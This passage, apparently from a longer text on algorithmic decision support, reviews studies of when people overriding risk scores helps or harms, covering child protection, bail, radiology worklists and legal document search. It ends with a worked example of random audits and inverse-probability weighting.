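The later paper also compares wrongly flagged referrals with unflagged ones that had the same recomputed score, adjusting for allegation type, month and staff member. A wrong flag raised the odds of an investigation about 2.4-fold, and the families investigated because of one were less likely to need services afterwards. The first result did not meet the researchers' strict significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02), so they call it only a hint of commission errors. It fits with the earlier finding if staff partly corrected the wrong flags, investigating these families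 less often than correctly flagged ones but more often than they would have without a flag.

So hotline staff coped well with missing flags and less well with wrong ones, whereas mammogram readers did badly when a flag was missing. Differences between the tasks could explain this. A mammogram reader has to find a faint shape in an image, and without a flag may never look at the right spot. A hotline worker hears the allegation before seeing any score. Hotline staff also needed permission to reject a mandatory flag but not to investigate a family with a low score, which made the second kind of override easier.

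### Did staff spot the errors or ignore the scores?

The fault did not affect families at random, which complicates the comparison. A false zero changes a family's data only if the family has something on record, so the under-scored families probably had longer histories than the rest. Fogliato and colleagues found that under-scored referrals had about 1.7 times the odds of an investigation as correctly displayed referrals with the same recomputed score. If staff had merely undone the error, the odds would have been equal. Staff must have been reacting to something else about these families, perhaps something in the call itself.

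The recomputed score is also only the model's estimate, so when staff agree with it, they may both be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what investigators decided after visiting the family. For referrals displayed with a score between 11 and 15, more than half of the under-scored families that staff investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This is better evidence that the overrides corrected errors, because investigators did not see the score. But it covers only families that staff chose to investigate, so it has the selective labels problem.

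Whether staff can spot an error also depends on what kind of error it is. In the Allegheny fault, the software had the wrong data, but the right data were available in another system. Staff who read the file could reach a sound judgement without knowing how the model worked. A ranking system can also score a case wrongly from correct data, for instance because its training data included no similar cases. Nothing in the file would then contradict the score, so we can't infer from the Allegheny fault how well staff would do.

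Many of the staff had also learned the job before the tool existed and were used to interpreting raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who started later would do as well. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that hotline staff find out what happened to a family after their decision only in rare cases, such as a child's death, so experience on the job may not help much.

Staff did not achieve these good results by ignoring the scores entirely. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 71 per cent of families whose recomputed score merited a mandatory flag, up from 58 per cent. But they investigated these families at much the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores, and that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

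Middling scores may be different. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues studied transcripts of caseworkers discussing 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, where some teams had access to a similar tool. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores, and the researchers found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision.

When the Douglas County caseworkers disagreed with the score, they explained why the tool must be wrong. Some of their reasons were sound, because the score left out what the caller had just reported, such as a recent divorce or a fresh injury. Other reasons were based on guesses about how the tool worked. For example, caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records. The study has no data on what later happened to the children, so it can't show how many of these overrides were corrective.

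The caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. When a person and the software make the same error, it will therefore tend to go uncorrected, and the organisation will record it as agreement.

If staff in Allegheny treated middling scores in the same way, the gap between 60 and 30 per cent shows that they read the files, but not that they noticed anything wrong with the tool. The distinction makes no difference to the child, but it matters to the county, because staff who had noticed a pattern of wrong scores could have reported it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that staff did not detect it. But the researchers add that staff might then have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

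Staff may also override a score without thinking it is wrong. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the score as one part of a "holistic consideration of risk", so staff may accept that a family is at high risk and still decide against a visit, perhaps because an investigator went there last month.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties, because it compares families whose scores staff could see with similar families whose scores they could not. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one from a large county in Colorado. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

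Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed the referrals that had arrived since their last meeting. For a random half of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not take the current allegation into account. Staff recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available, but they did not have to follow it.

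The researchers judged the results using statewide hospital records, which cover every child in the trial, including those the county did not investigate. The county's own files could not have shown what happened to most of those children.

According to the February 2026 version of the paper, staff investigated about 30 per cent of children with or without the tool. Yet children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, at about 13.2 per 100 children compared with 16.6 in the group without scores. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores.

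The first of these results is less certain than it sounds, with a p-value of 0.068 and a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. The index does pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.046, and all six of its components moved in the right direction. Grimon and Mills had specified the components in advance, but not how to combine them.

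Staff investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, and the tool hardly changed this, so the improvement did not come from following the scores. An earlier draft reported that the tool made staff slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That result disappeared when the researchers removed 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool.

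A flat pattern like this need not mean that staff chose badly. The current allegation often determines by law whether they investigate. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently (30 per cent of children with a score of 20 had been investigated in the previous year), so another investigation might achieve little. The score predicts a child's risk, but staff have to judge how much good an investigation would do.

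The tool changed which children staff chose to investigate at each level of risk. Grimon and Mills show this with the children whom staff decided *not* to investigate. The groups with and without scores were alike at the start, and nobody visited these children, so if those in one group were later healthier, its staff must have been better at recognising who was safe. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool. Investigators, who had not seen the score, also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited with the tool in use, compared with 6 per cent without it.

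The most direct evidence about overrides comes from children with a score of 20 whom staff left uninvestigated. Without the tool, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 0.1 with the tool. This estimate, too, falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.070). Staff left the highest-scoring children uninvestigated about as often with the tool as without it, but they were apparently much better at choosing which ones.

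The score was not necessarily wrong for every one of these children. A score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance of foster care, so about half of the children with that score would be expected to stay at home. Staff were adding information that the tool lacked, which takes less skill than detecting a faulty score but is probably more useful.

### Why would a score help people who do not follow it?

Grimon and Mills's explanation is that the tool shifted staff's attention to information it did not contain. With the family's history summed up in a single number, staff could focus on how the new allegation fitted into that history, or on who was looking after the child.

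When a score was available, the notes that staff took at their meetings were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits of having a score were concentrated in complicated referrals. For instance, the harm index fell by about 0.1 where the notes expressed uncertainty, and not at all elsewhere.

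The changes in word counts are small, and a word like "new" can appear for many reasons. The explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted staff to think harder about a family's past.

The size of the benefit is another reason for caution. Staff still investigated 30 per cent of children, and the harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations across the whole group, so the average investigation must have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than before (0.05/0.30). Children the county placed in foster care during the trial had a harm index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. Choosing visits better could produce a gain of 0.17, but that is a lot to gain from a number that summarises records staff could already read.

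### Would the tool have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the software decided by itself, because the law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They used the families for whom staff had seen no score, and divided the children into four groups:

- Where staff and the rule would both have investigated, the outcome is known.
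- The outcome is also known where neither would have done so.
- Where staff investigated but the rule would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit.
- Where only the rule would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm the child actually suffered, and tried a range of values for that benefit.

The third assumption favours the software because it treats dropping those visits as harmless. Even so, staff with scores did slightly better than the rule unless a visit prevented more than one standard deviation of harm, and about equally well if it did. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the abstract's statement that people and software together "would outperform" automation is stronger than this exercise can support. It is fairer to say that staff with discretion did at least about as well as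 the rule, even under assumptions that strongly favoured it.

The comparison also covers only this particular tool. It had no information about the current allegation, and its designers trained it to predict foster care, not the benefit of a visit. Software with better data might do better than the staff. Grimon and Mills's calculation for an imaginary rule with perfect foresight suggests there is room for improvement, provided investigations help children a lot.

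A milder form of automation would have required the county to investigate every child above a certain score. When staff could not see the scores, such a rule might have protected children with a score of 20, because those whom staff did not investigate came to so much harm. Once staff could see the scores, the rule would have added little, because the high-scoring children they still did not investigate did about as well as the average child.

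### A trial in which staff did follow the scores

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a newer trial that suggests the opposite about how staff use a score. Supervisors in Northampton County received a risk score alongside the usual case records for a random selection of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. With the score, they arranged more services and more foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others. The families of the highest-risk children later had fewer new referrals for maltreatment.

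The score shifted action towards high-scoring cases in Northampton, as in Allegheny, but not in the two Colorado counties. The decisions may have been too different to compare directly. The Colorado teams were choosing whom to visit based on a phone call. Baron and colleagues studied supervisors who decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, apparently at a later stage, when more information was available. Allegheny's mandatory flag also pushed staff towards investigating high-scoring cases, whereas the Colorado tools only supplied a number.

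The two trials also had different results for later referrals, which fell in Northampton. In Colorado, the estimated fall was only 5 per cent and could easily be due to chance, even though hospital visits did fall. New referrals are a doubtful measure of harm because they depend on someone reporting the family. In Colorado, referrals from the police, which investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5 per cent, while those from schools rose by 7.6 per cent, though neither change was statistically significant. Part of the fall in Northampton might also have come from the extra foster-care placements, since neighbours and teachers have less reason to report a family when the child no longer lives there.

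Both trials tested the effect of giving people a predicted score while leaving the decision to them. Children seem to have benefited in both places, but the trials don't show whether the supervisors in Northampton would have done better or worse by following the score even more closely.

### Racial disparities

Overrides could make a system fairer or less fair, depending on whose scores people reject. In Allegheny County, staff investigated referrals involving a Black child more often than other referrals, both before and after the tool was introduced. Fogliato and colleagues compared these rates with the rates that would have resulted if the software alone had selected the same number of referrals, taking those with the highest scores.

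| Share of referrals investigated | At least one Black child | No Black child | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

On these figures, the tool did not change the gap, and human discretion kept it from growing. Staff responded to the scores in much the same way whatever the child's race, but they also considered other things, which narrowed the gap. Some judges, by contrast, have rejected bail recommendations more readily for one group.

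Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the same tool. They used a longer run of data, 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, and compared those involving Black children with those involving White children. The gap in investigation rates was 10.9 percentage points before the tool, and the tool reduced it by 3.3 points. The gap in the share of referrals leading to foster care within three months fell by nearly half. The gaps also varied less between staff members, and fewer staff had very large ones.

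Most of the reduction came from referrals with the highest scores, where the gap in investigations shrank by 6.0 points, or about two thirds. The tool recommends an investigation by default at these scores, so the gap narrowed most where staff had the least room for their own judgement. This casts some doubt on the idea that human discretion is what protects families from unequal treatment.

The two Allegheny studies conflict less than they seem to, because one compares staff using the tool with the tool alone, and the other compares them with staff working without it. Their findings do differ on whether the gap changed when the tool was introduced, but Fogliato and colleagues had fewer than a third as many referrals, none after 2017, and their estimates are uncertain enough to allow for a fall of about 3 points. The reduction also may not have lasted at every level of risk. In Rittenhouse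 and colleagues' yearly figures, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly returned, but it stayed down at the highest scores.

In the Colorado trial, without the tool, staff were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the difference almost disappeared. However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the county had investigated strictly by score, it would have visited significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did on their own. In Northampton, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

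A smaller gap is an improvement only if the decisions do not get worse. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked this by counting referrals that staff did not investigate but that were followed by a foster care placement within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent of referrals involving White children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent of those involving Black children. Investigations that did not lead to a placement also became slightly less common for both groups, but more common at the highest scores.

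Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county. They compared the years before and after its arrival, so other changes could have affected the result in ways a randomised trial would guard against. The measure also counts a missed case only if the child later came to the county's attention again and a court agreed to the placement. If a child was harmed after a mistaken decision but nobody called again, the measure counts that decision as correct.

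## When does human override make things worse?

Studies have found that radiologists who changed the order of their worklists read more slowly, and that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode. In document search, human help did not improve on a fully automatic system. Child-protection staff who could depart from a risk score, however, did at least about as well as the score alone would have.

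### Changing the order of a worklist

The most direct study of people reordering a queue is *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 2.4 million diagnoses at a large radiology practice. The practice assigned scans to doctors' queues at random and expected doctors to read them in order of arrival. Doctors often skipped ahead to a scan like the one they had just read or to one they expected to finish quickly, and they did this more as they gained experience.

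Simply comparing reading times would be misleading, because doctors may depart from the assigned order more when they are already working fast. Random assignment avoids this problem, because chance decided whether a queue contained a quick scan, or one similar to the previous scan, and so how much opportunity the doctor had to depart from the order. The researchers used these differences in opportunity to estimate how much reading time a departure adds.

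They could also separate the drawback of choosing from the benefit of grouping, because similar scans sometimes came up one after the other by chance, giving the doctor the benefit of repetition without having to choose. The table's estimates come from the online appendix by Ibanez and colleagues and adjust for scan type and number of images. The baseline is the first scan in the queue when it is neither similar to the last one nor the quickest available.

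| Next scan | Reading time for a doctor new to the practice |
|---|---|
| First in the queue, and similar to the last by luck | 1% shorter |
| Chosen out of order, neither similar nor quickest | 8% longer |
| Chosen out of order because it is similar | 5% longer |
| Chosen out of order because it looks quickest | 14% longer |

Reading similar scans in a row saves time, but less than it takes to find a similar scan. Looking for the quickest scan wastes even more time, perhaps because the doctor has to compare more of the list. Doctors who had deviated a lot in the past were no faster later. The estimated slowdown from deviating shrinks only slowly with experience, by about 1.5 percentage points for every 50,000 scans a doctor has read.

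Pearson, in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, reports that deviations lengthened reading times by 13 per cent overall, or 2,494 hours a year for the practice. Even a small slowdown matters in a busy department. In the earlier example, one radiologist needs ten minutes per scan and is busy 80 per cent of the time. If choosing which scan to read next made reading 5 per cent slower overall, the average wait would rise from 40 minutes to about 55.

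The assigned order was not an AI ranking, though, and took no account of how ill the patient was. The study measured speed, not accuracy or patients' health. A radiologist who jumps ahead to a patient with a suspected haemorrhage may lose a minute and still do the right thing. The doctors in this study mostly seem to have been trying to work faster, but changing the order did not make them faster.

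### How to judge a bail judge's overrides

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended) and recommended detention for the riskiest 16 per cent.

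Judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

It is hard to say whether these overrides were good ones. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, which is the selective labels problem again. A judge may also override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people, even if she agrees about who is riskiest. The researchers dealt with both difficulties in three steps:

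1. Take all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off. Within a given shift, defendants came before judges more or less at random, so every judge saw a similar mix. Some judges released nearly all the defendants in this group, and others released fewer. Plot each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, and extend the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if judges had released the whole group.
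2. Repeat this for many cut-offs. The result is an estimate of the misconduct rate under the algorithm at each release rate.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same way gets the same misconduct rate, so the comparison does not penalise strictness.

After an adjustment for luck, about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Angelova and colleagues later published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* with the same main result.

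They also estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than a random choice of whom to release. The averages show how this can happen. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 per cent of defendants would have missed court or been arrested again. The rate was 15.9 per cent among the 83 per cent who were released, which implies a rate of only about 9 per cent for the detained defendants if they had been freed. On average, then, the detained defendants were lower-risk than those released.

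That 9 per cent is very rough, because a small error in the 14.7 would change it a lot. The 69 per cent is also uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the 90 per cent. Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate but raise the number of incidents, from about 13 per 100 defendants to about 15.

The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on the extended lines. Without them, and with no assumption about what detained defendants would have done, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. But the lines need not extend far, because many judges released almost everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the rest, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse.

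A more practical objection is that the study counts defendants who could not pay their bail as detained, so detention depended partly on how much money they had. Some of the bad results may therefore reflect judges setting bail at the wrong amount rather than misjudging who was dangerous, although the effect on the defendant and the city is the same.

### What the better judges did

The data were too noisy to identify confidently which individual judges beat the algorithm, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very likely did worse than the algorithm with all the others. Some of the others probably did slightly worse too. The differences between judges were fairly stable, as a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

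The better judges did not override less often than the others. By contrast, Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse employees. Police work was the only part of a judge's background that mattered, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The groups did not differ noticeably in years of experience, sex, race, political affiliation or legal training.

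Both groups of judges treated the facts known to the algorithm in much the same way. Models of each group's decisions, built from those facts alone, would have produced nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their model's would have, and the other judges' decisions led to more. The difference between the groups must therefore have come from information that the algorithm lacked.

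Some of that information was in the written report each judge received. The weaker judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither was strongly related to risk. They gave too little weight to warnings that predicted misconduct, such as a violent charge or a pretrial officer's note of an aggravating factor. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges reported giving more to mental health, drug use and money.

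The weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. Occasionally a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge usually had nothing to do with the original release. Over their next four shifts, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants, while the better judges did not change their behaviour.

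The better judges relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as drug treatment, supervision or an order to stay away from the victim. Better prediction may therefore not fully explain their results. If treatment and supervision work, some of the defendants they released stayed out of trouble because of the conditions. That would still be a good use of discretion, but an algorithm that only recommends release or detention could not match it, however well it predicted risk.

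### Overrides for reasons other than the case

People can also follow or override a recommendation because of the personal consequences they might face. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows this using a policy change in Kentucky. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*, the state had scored defendants' risk since 1976, and by 2011 it classed them as low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

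The recommendation followed mechanically from a score that judges could already see, so it contained no new information about the defendant. Decisions without money bail still rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. This suggests that judges did not use algorithms only to predict misconduct.

The new policy also required judges to consider the score, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases, and that the effect of the recommendation alone was 30 to 40 per cent for cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low-risk.

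Albright's explanation is that if a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, whoever designed the recommendation shares the blame, whereas a judge who releases someone against advice takes the blame alone. The data do not record blame, so this is an inference, and judges may simply have treated the recommendation as an instruction. In the paper's current abstract, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

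If Albright is right, the risk of blame also affects overrides, and it falls mainly on judges who release defendants against a recommendation to detain. A released defendant may commit an offence that makes the news, whereas a judge who detains someone despite a recommendation to release will never learn that the defendant would have behaved. Blame can also help, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias.

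Money is a simpler motive for overriding the priority order. WVU Today's *As patients wait for imaging results WVU research links delays* (2023) describes a study by Bernardo Quiroga and colleagues of an online platform where radiologists working from home choose which non-emergency scans to read. These radiologists may earn a fixed fee per scan, however long it takes, according to AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology workflow protocols may delay healthcare*. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* reports that low-priority scans came back significantly sooner if they paid well for the work involved. Reading takes up little of the total turnaround time, so the difference came mainly from how soon a radiologist picked the scan.

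People can also follow advice more readily because it fits a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this by asking people to judge teachers and giving them a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

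The effect may depend on who decides and when. It did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm. In Kentucky, however, judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk. Overrides like these would make the final decisions unequal even if the algorithm treated both groups alike.

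### Document search with and without human selection

Lawyers who search millions of emails for evidence use software that suggests which documents to read next and learns from each decision. A 2016 exercise compared ways of choosing those documents, as part of the TREC series, which evaluates search methods. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) examine the results in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*. A fully automatic method competed with two teams whose members could intervene as they liked. All three got an immediate verdict, relevant or not, on each document they submitted. The verdicts came from earlier human reviews, so even the "automatic" method depended on human judgement about relevance.

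For a topic with 38 relevant documents, for example, a method's score was the share of those documents that appeared in its first 38 submissions. Across 34 topics, the automatic method averaged 0.71, and the human-assisted teams averaged 0.67 and 0.51. The difference between 0.71 and 0.67 is small enough to be due to chance, but 0.51 is too far below both for chance to explain.

The team that scored 0.67 had an advantage because it had read more than a hundred documents per topic before submitting any. On one topic, it read 83 documents and submitted the 38 it thought were relevant, and 33 of them were. It scored 0.87, but both rivals found 97 per cent of the relevant documents within their first 83. When Grossman and colleagues gave all three methods the same allowance for prior reading, the scores became 0.79, 0.67 and 0.61, and the gap between first and second was no longer likely to be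 due to chance.

The weakest team objected that selection bias may have affected its result. The official reviewers had read only some of the documents and counted the rest as irrelevant. They had read only 59 per cent of this team's top documents, compared with 88 per cent for the other two methods, so the team may have found relevant documents that nobody had checked.

Grossman and colleagues sampled the team's unreviewed documents and found that about 10 per cent were relevant, compared with 79 per cent of the reviewed ones. Unreviewed documents made up about two fifths of the team's top results, so counting the relevant ones would add roughly 4 points to its score, not enough to catch up. One of the three researchers did the sampling without knowing which documents had been reviewed. The three also wrote the official overview of the exercise, so they were not outsiders.

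The exercise had only two human-assisted teams, each with its own software and working methods, so it is weak evidence about people in general. On some topics human selection found more with less effort, but no human-assisted method did so consistently. This surprised Grossman and colleagues, who had seen the best human-assisted searches win earlier TREC contests.

### Why did child-protection staff do better?

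Part of the difference comes from what each study compared. The Colorado trial compared staff who had a score with staff who had none. The bail study compared judges who had a score with the score alone, which is a harder test. On that test, the Colorado staff were only about level with the software.

The algorithms' tasks also differed. The bail algorithm predicted the outcome that the researchers used to judge it, which gave it an advantage. The Colorado tool predicted foster care, while the researchers counted injuries and other harm.

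Even so, most bail judges did worse than chance would suggest, and child-protection staff did not. Four differences between the settings might explain why.

| | Bail | Radiology queue | Document search | Child protection in Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information the system lacked | A few facts in a written report | The doctor's last scan and likely reading times | Anything the team could find out | The new allegation |
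| Feedback on past decisions | Only for released defendants | Little sign of any | On every document | Probably rare |
| Goal | One, set by law | Order of arrival; doctors wanted speed | One, shared by all | Several |
| Who decided | One judge | One doctor | Teams | About five people together |
| Effect of human discretion | Mostly worse | Slower | No better, or worse | About level with the software |

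The strongest evidence that override helps is for cases where the human has information the system lacks. The better bail judges outperformed the model of their own habits, which they could only have done by using facts outside the algorithm's data. Angelova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

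But extra information made the weaker judges worse, and radiologists lost time by using what they knew about their scans. The kind of information probably matters. The Colorado tool left out the new allegation, which bears directly on the decision to investigate. The bail judges had fewer useful facts to add and many distracting ones. They usually decided before the hearing, from a report that largely repeated what the algorithm had used. The hearing generally took less than five minutes, by video, and the judge typically asked no questions.

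**Feedback on past overrides** ought to help, but none of these studies varied it, so this is a conjecture. The bail results fit it fairly well, since years on the bench did not make judges better, as one would expect if experience rarely taught them which detentions were unnecessary. But the document-search teams had immediate feedback on everything they submitted and still did not beat the automatic method, perhaps because it learned from the same feedback. Child-protection staff also did reasonably well even though they seldom learn how their decisions turned out.

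Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a US hospital system, where software flagged lung scans with a suspected blood clot and moved them to the top of the worklist. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of these flags in the first year and 12 per cent in the second. The researchers cannot tell whether the radiologists had learned that the flags were usually right or had stopped checking them.

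Later scans of the same patients do not show whether the radiologist or the software was right when they disagreed. Only 3.8 per cent of patients had another scan within 30 days, and they were not a random sample. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not flag, both found no clot in 54 per cent of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

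The radiologists differed from one another as much as the judges did. Some rejected half of the flags and others almost none, and experience did not explain the difference. Radiologists who opened the software's alerts with moderate frequency agreed with 91 per cent of its flags. Those who opened them rarely agreed with 81 per cent, as did those who opened them most. The radiologists who rarely opened alerts may have been ignoring the software, and those who opened them most may have been checking it closely, although both groups overrode it at the same rate.

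Agreement about the goal is not enough to make overrides accurate. Bail judges had a single goal, set by law, and most did badly at it. They might have had other aims, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates, so the researchers tried several definitions of misconduct, including one weighted by the social cost of each offence. About nine in ten judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness either, since the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

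Disagreement about the goal clearly affects behaviour, though. Radiologists paid by the scan changed the order in ways that served their own interests more than the hospital's. Such disagreement also makes overrides harder to judge. Angelova and colleagues warn that their method would not work for sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims at once and the algorithm usually predicts only some of them.

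**Group decisions** are the most speculative of the four. Five people discussing a referral may catch a colleague's odd reasoning, while a judge working alone who has just read about a murder has nobody to point out that it has no bearing on the next defendant. The Colorado teams discussed every referral, with or without the score, so the trial cannot show what the discussion contributed. In Northampton County, supervisors received the score, and children seem to have benefited there too.

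A group of judges would help most with errors that differ from person to person, such as an overreaction to last night's case, and less with errors they share, such as the belief that an out-of-state address makes someone a bad risk. If one judge in ten can beat the algorithm, a panel of five chosen at random has only a 41 per cent chance of including at least one such judge, and the others would still have to recognise who was right.

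## How can the cases nobody opened be checked?

A log of overrides can't show how many cases a ranking system misses, because it covers only the cases that staff opened. In the invented example of 1,000 alerts, the log lists the 71 harmless alerts that the security team dismissed, but none of the 11 real ones left unread.

Retraining the software on the alerts the team read mostly repeats the selection. Of the 29 real attacks among those alerts, 27 are of the familiar kind, so the new data add little about the unfamiliar kind, which accounts for most of the missed attacks. The team will see fewer false alarms and may conclude that the system has improved at detecting both kinds of attack.

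To learn about the unread alerts, the team has to open some of them, chosen without regard to which ones look promising.

### Setting aside 20 of the 100 slots

In a random audit, people review cases picked at random, regardless of score. Suppose the team still reads the top 80 alerts but picks the other 20 it reads at random from the 920 ranked below them. If 3 of the real alerts it used to find were in ranks 81 to 100, the top 80 contain 26 real alerts and the other 14 are among the 920.

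On average, the draws include 20 × 14/920 real alerts, or about 0.3. The team gives up 3 finds to make these draws, a net loss of about 2.7 finds a round. In roughly three rounds out of four, the draws include no real alerts, and a manager could easily decide after a few weeks that they are a waste of time.

After 20 rounds, however, the team has made 400 draws and found about 6 real alerts, which corresponds to 14 in 920. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few finds. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of finds runs from about 2 to 13, which puts the missed alerts at roughly 5 to 30 a round.

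Without the audit, the team could say only that between 29 and 929 of its 1,000 alerts were real. It can now say that its top 80 probably contain between 46 and 84 per cent of the real ones (the true figure is 65). That range is still wide, and halving its width would take about four times as many draws.

The team also gets examples of what it has been missing. Between 8 and 10 of the 14 alerts below rank 80 are of the unfamiliar kind, so about 4 of the 6 it finds should be too. That would give the manager who thought such attacks were rare a good reason to reconsider.

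### Counting each case by its chance of review

The team now has two sets of results, one from alerts it was certain to read and one from alerts it read by chance. Inverse-probability weighting combines them. If a case had probability *p* of review, it counts as 1/*p* cases, because it stands in for all the similar cases that chance passed over:

$$\text{estimated total} = \sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

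Here *y* is 1 if the reviewed alert was real and 0 if it was not. The top 80 alerts had a review probability of 1, so each real one counts once. Each of the other 920 had a probability of 20/920, or 1 in 46, so each real one among the 20 drawn at random counts as 46.

The estimate from any one round is poor, at 26 if the draws find nothing and 72 if they find one attack. Over many rounds it averages 40, which is correct, because a real alert drawn with probability *p* adds 1/*p* to the total in a fraction *p* of rounds, or 1 on average.

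As with the urn repair for police patrols, every case needs some chance of review. A hospital can ensure this by reading every scan eventually, for instance by setting a maximum waiting time, but a team that reads a tenth of its alerts has to pick some at random. The organisation must also know each case's probability of review. That probability is unknown for alerts that analysts open on a hunch, so the team should leave them out of the estimate.

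### Sampling by score band or type

The team can give some of the 920 alerts a higher chance of being drawn than others. Suppose 9 of the 14 missed attacks are in ranks 81 to 200 and the other 5 are among the 800 alerts ranked lower. The team could draw 10 of its 20 alerts from each band and weight the finds to correct for the unequal chances.

| | 20 draws from all 920 | 10 draws from each band |
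|---|---|---|
| Weight of a find in ranks 81 to 200 | 46 | 12 |
| Weight of a find below rank 200 | 46 | 80 |
| Average finds from the draws, per round | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Finds given up, per round | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Standard error of the estimate of 14, after 20 rounds | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Sampling by band gives a slightly better estimate and loses fewer finds, but the improvement comes entirely from the upper band. Over the 20 rounds, the team makes only 200 draws from the bottom 800 alerts instead of about 350, so it learns less about the alerts that the system ranks as safest.

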